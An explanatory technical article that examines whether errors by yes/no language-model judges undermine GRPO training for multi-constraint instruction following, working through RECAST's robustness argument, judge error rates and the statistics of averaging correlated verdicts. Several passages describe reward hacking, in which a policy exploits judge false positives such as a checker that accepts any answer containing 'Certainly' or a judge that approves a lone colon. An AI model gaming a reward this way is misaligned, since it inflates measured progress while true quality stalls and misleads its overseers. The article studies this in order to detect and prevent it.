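# Is reward noise from yes/no LLM judges tolerable when training models to satisfy constraints?

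## What is being trained, and where do the judge's errors enter?

Instruction following is a large language model's ability to produce text that meets the requirements in a request. A request usually has several requirements, or *constraints*. For example, someone might want a summary under 200 words, in a formal tone, with the key figures and no jargon. Models do worse as the number of constraints grows. In *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o met every constraint in 22.5% of cases when instructions had five constraints, and in 6% when they had fifteen.

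Developers can train for this skill with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a checking procedure scores them, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A short program can count words but can't tell whether a letter sounds formal, so developers give that question to a second language model, a *judge*, which answers yes or no. Judges make mistakes, and a mistaken yes raises the score as much as a correct one. Guo and colleagues trained models in this way and concluded that the mistakes do little harm. Their argument depends on how the reward and the training algorithm work.

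### One instruction through the training loop

An instruction might ask for a letter telling residents how to prepare for a flood, with five constraints (K = 5) of the kinds in RECAST's data. The letter must be between 100 and 200 words long and open with the word "Dear". It must also keep a formal tone, give residents advice they can act on, and include an example from a past flood.

The model in training, called the *policy*, writes several letters for one instruction. The letters differ because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities it computes. Each letter is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one instruction form a *group* of size G. Here G is 4; Guo and colleagues used 16.

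Next comes the marking. A program counts the words and looks at the opening, which makes these two *rule-based checks*. The judge takes the other three constraints one at a time, reading the letter and returning yes or no for each. The *constraint reward* is the share of constraints that come back as satisfied:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(x,y,c_i)$$

Here x is the instruction, y is the rollout, and c_i is one of the constraints. The value of f is 1 if the check marks that constraint satisfied and 0 if not. Suppose the four letters get the following marks, all of them correct.

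| Letter | 100–200 words (rule) | Opens "Dear" (rule) | Formal tone (judge) | Usable advice (judge) | Past example (judge) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| B | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.8 | +0.45 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| D | yes | no | no | yes | no | 0.4 | −1.34 |

A harsher alternative, the *strict reward*, is 1 if the judge marks every constraint as satisfied and 0 otherwise. Letter A would then get 1 and the other three letters 0.

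The last column comes from GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The method it built on needed another model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that model and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. A rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

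$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

In the example, the group's mean is 0.7 and its standard deviation is about 0.22, so letter A is 1.34 standard deviations above the mean and letter D is 1.34 below it.

What remains is to change the policy, and this is where the *policy gradient* comes in. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) boils it down to a product of two things:

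$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

θ is the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and π is the probability the policy assigns to response y given instruction x. The gradient term is the direction in which to change the weights to make this particular letter more likely. The advantage multiplies that term, so the weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The policy shifts toward whichever of its own attempts scored above average, without ever receiving an example letter or a correction. The loop then repeats with new rollouts.

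Two mechanisms keep the policy's shifts small. GRPO stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the intended direction, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a frozen reference copy.

Training compares each response with the others in its group, so a group whose members all score the same contributes nothing. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the example of a model that attempts one maths problem eight times. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, the model has no difference between good and bad attempts to learn from. The same problem can occur with partial credit. Four flood letters that each score 0.8 all get an advantage of zero, even if each broke a different constraint.

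Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this gives questions with little spread in their rewards more weight in the update. The paper's variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, omits the division.

Now suppose the judge wrongly passes letter D's chatty tone as formal. D's reward rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The group mean rises to 0.75, the standard deviation falls to about 0.17, and the advantages become +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. This one wrong verdict changes the advantages of all four letters. Letter C, which the judge scored correctly on every constraint, is now pushed down twice as hard as before and as hard as D.

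The update also doesn't record which mark was wrong or which constraint lowered a letter's score. Guo and colleagues describe their reward as providing "an independent reward channel for each constraint", but these channels are averaged into one number per rollout, which GRPO applies to every token. Letter B was too long, but its positive advantage reinforces the whole text, including the surplus words.

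### What RECAST built

RECAST is mainly a method for producing instructions with many constraints. Guo and colleagues began with Tülu 3 Persona IF, a dataset of about 30,000 prompts with responses, and derived constraints from the responses. Programs extracted properties that code can check, such as length or a repeated keyword. A language model proposed subtler requirements that the response seemed to meet, and a filtering step removed those it did not. Language models then rewrote each original instruction to include the remaining constraints. Because each constraint comes from an existing response, at least one response already satisfies it.

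The resulting dataset, RECAST-30K, contains 29,939 instructions with an average of 13.4 constraints each, of which 8.6 need a judge and 4.8 can be checked by rules. Almost 79% of the instructions have ten or more constraints, and the maximum is over thirty. The nine rule-checked types include length, keywords, opening and closing words, capital letters and commas. The ten judged types include tone, emotion, style, factuality, helpfulness and role playing. Sample constraints include "Convey nostalgia and hopeful anticipation" and a request for "medically verified items" only.

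Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on RECAST-30K, then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning (GRPO) with the constraint reward. On average, the judge decides 8.6 constraints per rollout, nearly two thirds of those that count toward the reward. A group of 16 rollouts therefore needs about 138 verdicts from the judge, and a judge that errs one time in ten would get about 14 of them wrong in each group that GRPO compares.

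Guo and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning with *verifiable* constraints. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, traces the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the recipe behind the Tülu 3 models. There it meant replacing a learned scoring model with a program that compares the final answer with a reference or runs the code against tests. A word count is verifiable in this sense, since anyone can recount it. For judged constraints such as a formal tone, "verifiable" means only that a procedure exists which returns a yes or a no. RECAST defines these constraints as subjective ones that call for semantic understanding or qualitative judgment, so someone must decide whose reading counts before any mark can be called correct. Gupta and Joshi likewise say that the "true" reward in any reward check is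 whatever the designer intends, and that settling on it is already a choice.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the best-known form of LLM judging, in which the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. RECAST gives its judge a narrower task, which is to look at one constraint, ignore the rest of the instruction, write a short analysis and answer yes or no. The judge is instructed to be strict and to answer no if the response contains a small error, is ambiguous in places or gives too little information to decide.

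Guo and colleagues chose yes/no judgments because they wanted to train for meeting many constraints at once, and they accepted a coarser measure of how well a response meets each one. They concede that two helpful responses can still differ considerably in quality, which a graded score could capture.

### Kinds of judge error

Gupta and Joshi list several places where errors can enter such a loop: wrong answer keys, faulty extraction of the answer from the response, the checker itself, and any access that lets the policy tamper with the checker. Constraint training like RECAST's has no answer key, so the most important errors here are wrong verdicts from the checker. Rule-based checkers can also make mistakes (a string-matching program may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers), but whether a response meets a word count is less open to dispute than whether it has the right tone.

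A *false positive* is a violated constraint that the judge marks satisfied, like the chatty tone of letter D. A *false negative* is a satisfied constraint that the judge marks violated, as when it fails a formal letter on tone because of one friendly closing line. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of violated constraints that the judge marks satisfied, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of satisfied constraints that it marks violated. The two rates have different denominators, which a single accuracy figure obscures.

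*Youden's index*, J, combines them:

$$J = 1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}$$

A judge with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10% has a J of 0.7. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses J to measure how well a checker tells good work from bad. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one no better than chance, and negative for one that passes bad work more often than good. A judge can have a J of 0 and still be right most of the time. One that says yes to everything has an FPR of 100% and an FNR of 0, so its J is 0, but it is right 80% of the time if the policy meets four constraints out of five.

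Error rates don't show what triggers the errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguished two kinds of error, and Gupta and Joshi adopted the distinction. The chance of a *random error* depends only on whether the response truly meets the constraint, not on anything else in the instruction or response. Egashira and colleagues produced such errors by flipping the verdicts of an exact checker for arithmetic problems with a fixed probability, 20% in some runs and 50% in others. The closest equivalent in a real judge is a verdict that changes from one run to the next on the same letter, though such changes are not strictly random if borderline letters flip more often than clear ones. Developers often set the judge's sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. This makes its verdicts more repeatable, including the wrong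 ones.

A *systematic error* depends on some feature of the response or the constraint. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject correct answers that used a common piece of mathematical formatting. A similar error for the flood letter would be a judge failing any text with a contraction as informal, even if the rest is formal. A policy can learn to avoid such a feature or produce more of it, so the error rates can change during training, whereas the rates of purely random errors stay constant.

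Some systematic errors are *exploitable false positives*, meaning that the policy can produce their cause often enough to collect reward for it. Egashira and colleagues built an example in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", regardless of its arithmetic. Real judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language-model judges approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

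The condition about frequency matters because training has nothing to reinforce if no rollout contains the cause of the error. A judge that passes "convey nostalgia" regardless of the text also makes a systematic error, but that error doesn't favour any letter over the others.

When the policy learns to collect undeserved reward, the result can be *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or declines. This can't be detected from the reward curve, because the reward is calculated from the faulty verdicts. Detecting it requires a *reference check*, a trusted measure of true satisfaction that is kept out of the training reward. Egashira and colleagues could use the exact answers to their arithmetic problems. For tone or nostalgia, the usual candidate is careful human marking.

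### The argument that the noise is harmless

Guo and colleagues discuss judge errors in an appendix to RECAST, where they call the judge a model-based validator. They argue in five steps that their method is "intrinsically robust to residual validator errors".

1. The judge is mostly right. Its verdicts agree with those of human experts more than 90% of the time, a figure that comes from a human check on the filtering step in the data construction.
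2. Averaging dilutes the mistakes that remain. Each reward is a mean over many constraints, typically more than ten, so an occasional wrong verdict moves it only a little. Guo and colleagues restrict this step to *uncorrelated* false positives and false negatives, and the italics are theirs.
3. The algorithm tolerates what averaging leaves behind. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO optimise expected reward over large batches, and Guo and colleagues say that these methods are known to cope with moderate noise. They add a comparison with training on human preferences, where reward models that agree with people only 60–70% of the time have been enough to improve behaviour.
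4. A yes or no is easier to get right than a grade. Binary verdicts simplify the judge's task and make the signal steadier, and other researchers who evaluate text with checklists and rubrics report that such judgments can be robust in practice.
5. Serious harm would have been visible. Had the noise been catastrophic, training should have become unstable, or the policy should have picked up spurious patterns or hacked the reward. Guo and colleagues report steady improvement in the share of instructions whose constraints the model satisfies, and infer that the policy learned what the constraints mean despite minor errors in the marking.

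## How often do LLM judges misjudge a single constraint?

The claim that the judge is mostly right rests on one human check of the filtering step in RECAST's data construction. Guo and colleagues asked experts whether responses violated the constraints that the filtering model had discarded. The experts agreed with the model 90.1% of the time.

This check covers only "no" verdicts. Any constraint the model wrongly passed stayed among the 355,751 that survived the filter, which this check did not cover. The main text of the RECAST paper describes the check more loosely, as a review of randomly selected pairs of constraints and responses, but the appendix and its results table both define it as testing whether the response violates the discarded constraint. When Guo and colleagues argue that judge noise is harmless, they restate the result as over 90% agreement with human experts, without saying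 that it applies only to discarded constraints.

The figure has smaller problems too. Guo and colleagues don't report how many constraints the experts reviewed, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. They name GPT-4o as the filtering model in one appendix and DeepSeek-V3 in another. The experts also read responses from an existing dataset, paired with constraints that a model had written to fit them. During training, the judge instead evaluates attempts by a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters to meet about thirteen constraints at once. The paper's two other human checks found agreement of 94.6% and 95.7%, but they concern which of four rewritten instructions or four responses is best, so they don't test verdicts on single constraints.

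### What an accuracy figure hides

Even an accuracy figure that covered both verdicts would not show which kind of error a judge makes. Suppose two judges each mark 1,000 constraints, of which the responses meet 800, and each judge gets 900 right. All 100 of the lenient judge's errors are violations it passed, while the strict judge's are all satisfied constraints it rejected.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
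|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Violations passed (of 200) | 100 | 0 |
| Satisfied constraints rejected (of 800) | 0 | 100 |
| FPR | 50% | 0% |
| FNR | 0% | 12.5% |
| J | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| "No" verdicts that are correct | 100 of 100 | 200 of 300 |

Guo and colleagues' experts measured the quantity in the last row. The lenient judge gets a perfect score on it while passing half of all violations, and the strict judge catches every violation but scores 67%. A result of 90.1% could therefore come from a judge that catches nearly all violations or from one that misses most of them.

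### Are judges lenient or strict?

Measuring the two error rates separately requires trusted labels for individual constraints. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses 141 instructions with 653 constraints from two existing benchmarks. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the responses, because small models produce a natural mix of successes and failures. People labelled each constraint as met, partly met or violated. Three annotators labelled the same tenth of the instances and agreed closely (Fleiss' κ of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

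Lee and colleagues tested seven models as judges, four of them both with and without reasoning, for eleven sets of results. Accuracy ranged from 77.0% to 85.8%. The responses fully met 555 of the 653 constraints, so a judge that always answered yes would score 85.0%. Only three of the eleven results beat that, and by less than one percentage point. The judges do catch some violations, which always answering yes would not, so accuracy is a poor way to rank them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning performed most evenly across the three labels, yet its accuracy was 82.8%.

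The judges did best on satisfied constraints, worse on violated ones and worst on partly met ones. Most judges marked partly met constraints as fully met more often than as partly met. RECAST instructs its judge to answer no when a constraint is only partly met, so these verdicts would be false positives under its rules.

A second test had the opposite result. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) compared four candidate judges for a benchmark of long conversations. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had two strong models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2, write one answer that satisfied the constraint and one that broke it. The judges rejected 8.9% to 15.1% of the satisfying answers but passed only 0.7% to 1.7% of the violating ones. J was between 0.83 and 0.90, and nearly all the errors were false negatives.

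Much of the difference is probably due to how Canaverde and colleagues obtained their violations. A model told to break the formal tone of the flood letter can write slang from the first line, whereas a model that tries to be formal and fails may produce a formal letter with one chatty sentence, which is much easier to miss. Canaverde and colleagues had also removed constraints on which three of the four candidate judges often disagreed, such as "Write a creative response". So the FPR is probably too low. The FNR may be too high, because the labels record what the writing model was told to do and the team inspected only a subset by hand, so some answers labelled as satisfying a constraint may have failed.

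The evidence that judges are lenient is more relevant to training, because training produces failed attempts. Gupta and Joshi report figures from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the judge marks a rubric, a list of criteria much like a list of constraints. With several frontier models as the reference, a weak judge's false positives came to 10.3% on medical rubrics and 19.8% on scientific ones, and its false negatives came to 6.8% and 4.4%. They conclude that rubric judges err mostly by accepting what they should reject.

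### Constraints on which judges disagree

Some constraints are much harder to judge than others. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, built a test from the difficult ones. They collected criteria that people had written or checked for existing benchmarks, had a range of open models write responses, and asked four judges to mark the responses against the criteria. They discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then reassessed the remaining criteria one at a time. Items on which they now agreed became an easy set of 2,034. When they still disagreed, two reasoning models reviewed their arguments, and the items on which those two agreed became a hard set of 1,452. People who labelled a sample of 160 items matched the resulting labels 85% of the time, so a fair number of the labels are open to dispute.

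Pan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: satisfied criteria judged correctly (1 − FNR) and violated criteria judged correctly (1 − FPR). This gives J directly, though not the two rates behind it:

$$J = 2\times\text{balanced accuracy}-1$$

The table below applies this formula to their results and sets them beside J from Canaverde and colleagues' deliberate violations.

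| Judge | Deliberate violations | Disputed criteria, easy | Disputed criteria, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | not tested | 0.30 | not tested |

The same judge can look excellent or poor depending on the cases it gets. GPT-4o matters most here because Guo and colleagues use it as their default evaluator. On the part of the hard set closest to RECAST's instructions, which consists of single-turn instructions with several constraints, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing. OpenAI's o3 did best on the hard set as a whole, with a J of 0.70, but it was also one of the two models that settled the labels. Small models, which are attractive as judges because they are cheap, did badly even on the easy set.

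These error rates apply only to disputed criteria, because Pan and colleagues left out every criterion on which the judges agreed from the start. The 3,486 disputed items make up about 17% of the 20,685 criteria in the source benchmarks. If RECAST's constraints were disputed equally often, a rollout with 8.6 judged constraints would contain one or two disputed ones.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the marking procedure. Pan and colleagues compared marking the whole list in one pass with marking each criterion separately, and answering immediately with giving a reason first. On a sample from both sets, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 63.4% with the whole list and no reasons, and 82.2% with separate criteria and reasons. That raises J from 0.27 to 0.64. The smaller Qwen2.5-32B improved from 61.0% to 77.4%. RECAST's judge already uses the best of the four arrangements, taking constraints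 one at a time and writing a short analysis. This arrangement also takes the most computation, because every constraint needs its own call to the judge.

Having judges assess each criterion separately and give reasons reduces the differences between them but doesn't remove them. When three judges marked the same set of responses in one pass without reasons, the rate of satisfied constraints they reported ranged from 55% to 80%. With the better procedure, the range was 62% to 74%.

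### Which types of constraint are judged worst?

Pan and colleagues sorted their criteria into thirteen types and compared four judges on each. Most of the judges had trouble with five types: staying within a topic, following a format or structure, meeting a general standard of quality, completing the task, and keeping up a role or persona. Accuracy on role and persona ranged from 71.1% to 81.6%. The judges did better on tone, which seems just as subjective, with accuracy from 79.0% to 87.0%. GPT-4o's lowest accuracy was 61.3%, on putting things in a given order, which seems like an objective requirement.

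Pan and colleagues think some of these types lack a clear standard, while others require close checking against the text. They suggest programs may be better suited to checking format. This matters for RECAST because Guo and colleagues list format, style and background information as the three most common types among the judged constraints. Role playing, which is also hard for judges to assess, is among the three least common.

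Errors that cluster in this way are partly systematic. A judge that often misreads structure will repeat the mistake across many instructions, and a judge that gets one formatting constraint wrong may well get a related one wrong in the same response. Averaging reduces the noise from such correlated mistakes less than it would if they were independent.

### How stable are the verdicts?

Lee and colleagues also measured how often a judge's verdict changes when it is run five times on the same input at temperature 1. The share of constraints that received more than one label ranged from 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. Four models were tested with and without reasoning. Reasoning made all four more even across labels, but it made three of them less consistent from run to run. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of constraints with more than one label rose from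 2.9% to 14.1%.

With the temperature at zero, they then changed the prompt in three ways: they reordered the constraints, formatted the list differently, or moved the sections of the prompt around. Between 2.9% and 10.5% of verdicts changed. None of these changes reworded the judge's instructions, so the figures measure sensitivity to layout, and rewording could have a larger effect. For several of the commercial models, the least stable verdicts were about whether a response stays faithful to a text supplied with the instruction.

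Of the verdicts that switched between right and wrong when the layout changed, 42% to 64% became wrong, depending on the judge. A new layout therefore affects which constraints the judge gets wrong more than how many it gets wrong.

Changing the response had a similar effect. Lee and colleagues paraphrased sentences or rearranged the text, and people confirmed that every constraint kept its label, but between 3.6% and 7.5% of verdicts still changed. This kind of instability directly harms GRPO training because the rollouts in a group often differ in these ways. Two equally formal flood letters can get different marks for tone, and GRPO then trains the model towards the one with the higher mark.

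### Is a yes or no more reliable than a grade?

Guo and colleagues cite two papers on evaluation with checklists to support the claim that yes/no verdicts are easier to get right than graded scores, but they report no comparison of their own. The benchmarks above don't compare the two either. Pan and colleagues treat graded ratings as out of scope, and Canaverde and colleagues asked their judges only for a yes or a no.

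The nearest evidence comes from the middle label in Lee and colleagues' test, which marks a constraint as partly met. The judges were bad at recognising these cases, which suggests that extra options add mistakes. But a yes/no judge would still have to call each one met or unmet, and they made up 33 of the 98 constraints that responses failed to meet in full. RECAST's strict instructions may make the judge more likely to answer no, although Guo and colleagues don't report how well this works.

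Mistakes in yes/no verdicts also change the reward more. A judge that wavers between yes and no gives the constraint either full credit or none, while wavering between 6 and 7 out of 10 moves the score only a little. So a yes/no format could reduce the number of errors and still produce a noisier reward on borderline responses. This part of the argument is plausible but unproven, and settling it would require collecting both kinds of verdict on the same responses and comparing them with human labels.

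### Why error rates shift during training

A judge's error rates can change during training even if the judge does not, because each rate is an average over the responses that the judge happens to read. Suppose a judge passes 2% of blatant violations and 40% of subtle ones. Early in training, four violations in five are blatant, and the FPR is

$$0.8\times 2\%+0.2\times 40\% = 9.6\%$$

The judge reliably penalises blatant violations, so the policy learns to avoid those first. Once four in five of the remaining violations are subtle, the FPR is

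$$0.2\times 2\%+0.8\times 40\% = 32.4\%$$

The percentages are invented, but the benchmarks suggest a real gap of this kind. Judges caught nearly all the violations that Canaverde and colleagues created deliberately, but most judges in Lee and colleagues' benchmark tended to mark partly met constraints as fully met.

A judge's accuracy can rise even when it gets no better at catching violations. The lenient judge from the earlier table passes half of all violations and makes no other mistakes. If the policy improves from meeting 80% of its constraints to meeting 95%, the judge's accuracy rises from 90% to 97.5% because there are fewer violations to miss.

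Gupta and Joshi collected measurements of such shifts. The largest comes from *Variation in Verification* (2025), which studied judges that check answers to problems without an answer key. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted (its FPR) rose from 32% to 83%. Its false negative rate was 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Using GPT-4o to select among answers helped most when the model writing them was of weak to medium strength. These results are relevant to constraint judges, which also work without an answer key, but the study compared different models and did not follow one policy through training.

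The medical rubrics come closer to RECAST's situation because researchers followed a policy through training. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% under the weak judge, with no such trend under a strong one. This share counts mistakes among new credits, so it is not an FPR and can also grow because the policy is running out of real improvements to make. The increase is still a problem for training, because a growing part of the apparent progress is false.

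Gupta and Joshi find that learned checkers, and rewards that a policy generates for itself, lose accuracy as the policy changes. They call this loss a hypothesis for checkers that compare answers with a reference. They note that no one has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, whether tests on fixed responses understate how often a policy produces exploitable false positives.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes one way to look for a shift during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different model family marks the same responses as the training judge. The researchers record the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger one rejects, and they compare the two judges' overall scores. A fixed bias in either judge moves its score curve by a constant amount, so it can't widen the gap between the curves over time. The stronger judge also makes mistakes,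 so its marks are only the best available estimate of the truth.

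## How much noise does averaging over constraints remove?

Guo and colleagues argue that a wrong verdict matters little because it is one of a dozen or more being averaged. Whether they are right depends on how the errors affect that average. Errors can shift it in a predictable direction (*bias*) or scatter it around its expected value (*variance*). Averaging reduces variance but not bias.

### The bias stays

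Let t be the truth about one constraint (1 if the response satisfies it, 0 if not) and v the judge's verdict. A violated constraint gets a yes with probability FPR, and a satisfied one with probability 1 − FNR. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid t]=\mathrm{FPR}+J\,t$$

Gupta and Joshi give this formula for a checker that returns a single verdict per response. Averaging it over all K constraints gives the expected reward, where s is the share of constraints that the response truly satisfies:

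$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]=\mathrm{FPR}+J\,s$$

The expected reward does not depend on K, the number of constraints. If a judge has an FPR and an FNR of 0.1, then J is 0.8, and the expected reward is 0.9 for a response that meets every constraint and 0.1 for one that meets none, whether the instruction has five constraints or fifty. At these error rates, false positives and false negatives cancel on average only for a response that satisfies exactly half of its constraints.

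If every constraint has the same error rates, this does limited harm. The expected rewards move closer together but stay in the right order, and GRPO removes the constant part when it subtracts the group mean. Unequal error rates do more harm because they make training favour the constraints that are easier to judge. In Pan and colleagues' results, GPT-4o's J is 0.69 on the easier disputed criteria and 0.12 on the hard ones. With such a judge, meeting an easily judged constraint raises the expected reward almost six times as much as meeting one that is hard to judge. Averaging over more constraints of both kinds doesn't correct this bias.

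Essay grading shows that bias can survive averaging. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model graded every essay three times, each time giving five sub-scores that added up to at most 1,000 points. One judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the other eleven averaged between 23 and 189 points below them. Random errors would nearly cancel over almost 15,000 sub-scores per judge, so they don't explain differences this large. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and have flaws, but the 219-point gap between the most lenient and the harshest judge doesn't depend on them.

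### The scatter shrinks if the errors are independent

The variance of a yes/no verdict is the probability of a yes times the probability of a no. With both error rates at 0.1, that is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for satisfied and violated constraints alike, a standard deviation of 0.3. If errors on different constraints are independent, averaging K verdicts divides the variance by K:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\frac{\sigma^2}{K}=\frac{0.09}{13}\approx 0.0069$$

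The standard deviation for 13 constraints is the square root of this, about 0.083. Averaging therefore removes nearly three quarters of the standard deviation of a single verdict, but the remaining noise is still about as large as the value of one constraint, 1/13 or 0.077.

RECAST does somewhat better because programs check some of its constraints. If the rule-based checks make no mistakes, only the 8.6 judged constraints out of an average instruction's 13.4 add noise:

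$$\mathrm{SD}(R)=\frac{\sqrt{8.6\times 0.09}}{13.4}\approx 0.066$$

If a judge runs at temperature zero and gives the same verdicts every time, its mistakes can still make the reward vary between equally good responses that are worded differently. Averaging over constraints reduces this noise in the same way, provided that a mistake on one constraint doesn't make a mistake on another more likely.

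### What correlation does to the average

Guo and colleagues' restriction to uncorrelated errors matters a great deal. Let r be the correlation between the judge's verdicts on any two constraints, once the truth about both is given. The variance of the average then has two parts. Each of the K verdicts contributes its own variance, σ², and each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs contributes rσ²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\frac{K\sigma^2+K(K-1)\,r\,\sigma^2}{K^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\bigl[1+(K-1)\,r\bigr]$$

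The factor in square brackets is the penalty for correlation. At K = 13 and r = 0.2 it is 3.4, which raises the standard deviation from 0.083 to 0.153. Dividing K by the same factor shows how many independent constraints would give equally good averaging:

$$K_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,r}=\frac{13}{3.4}\approx 3.8$$

So thirteen constraints reduce the noise about as much as four independent ones would. As K grows, this effective number rises toward a limit of 1/r, which is 5 for a correlation of 0.2.

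The table gives the standard deviation of the reward when both error rates are 0.1 and the judge marks every constraint.

| Constraints (K) | Independent errors | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.180 | 0.216 |
| 13 | 0.083 | 0.153 | 0.200 |
| 30 | 0.055 | 0.143 | 0.194 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.134 | 0.190 |

With r = 0.2, increasing the number of constraints from 13 to 30 lowers the noise by only 0.01. Even an unlimited number of constraints would leave as much noise as five constraints with independent errors. For RECAST's mix of judged and rule-checked constraints, the same correlation raises the standard deviation from 0.066 to about 0.104.

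### Why one judge's errors on one response go together

The errors are unlikely to be independent. The same model reads the same text for every constraint, so a feature that sways one verdict can sway others. Suppose a flood letter is written in polished official prose, but its advice is vague and its "past example" is only a passing mention of earlier floods. The judge should say yes to formal tone, but the polish may also lead it to say yes wrongly to the constraints on advice and the past example. Length can have the same effect, since judges are known to favour long answers. A judge that misreads the letter as addressed to officials rather than residents may also get every constraint that depends on the audience wrong.

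Psychologists who study human raters call this a *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. The risk is greatest when the judge marks the whole list in one call, because its earlier verdicts are in its context when it writes the later ones.

Sunkavalli measured the halo in the Portuguese essays, where each judge gave all five sub-scores in one call. Some correlation between sub-scores reflects real quality, because good writers tend to do well on several qualities. To account for this, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model of each essay's quality, each judge's harshness and each sub-score's difficulty, then measured the correlation between the residuals. It averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. At 0.26, averaging over thirteen constraints would remove about as much noise as averaging over three independent ones.

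When six of the cheaper judges gave each sub-score in a separate call, their median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. For 13 constraints, that would raise the effective number from 2.8 to 4.5. RECAST's judge already takes constraints one at a time, so the lower correlation is the better guide to it. Separate calls don't eliminate the correlation, though, because the same model still judges the same response.

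These figures are only a rough guide to constraint judging because they come from graded essay scores rather than yes/no verdicts, and the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. Sunkavalli found correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 when analysing the human raters alone, but 0.36 to 0.59 for the same raters when the analysis also included language models. A value of 0.2 for constraint judges is therefore a plausible guess. Using human judges instead wouldn't guarantee independent errors. On two sets of English essays, the more halo-prone of the two trained human raters had a halo at least as strong as any language model's.

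Marking each criterion in a separate call also costs less than the number of requests suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three fast, low-priced language models and found that marking one criterion at a time cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as marking the same rubrics whole.

### Would more judges help?

If one judge's errors are correlated, one possible remedy is to have several judges vote on each constraint. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

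The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula for the effective number of constraints also works for judges and gives 2.18 effective votes for the panel of nine. Five judges provide 1.96, and no number of judges with this correlation could provide more than about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. In Kohli's simulations, independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

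Gupta and Joshi cite this result as evidence that judge errors are correlated. It is, but Kohli's 0.39 can't be used as r in the constraint reward. Kohli compared different judges on the same question, whereas the constraint reward averages one judge's answers to different questions. Kohli also recorded only whether a judge was wrong, while the average depends on the direction of the mistake. If a judge wrongly passes one constraint and wrongly fails another, the errors cancel and the reward is still correct. Averaging doesn't remove errors that go in the same direction, like the undeserved credit for a polished letter.

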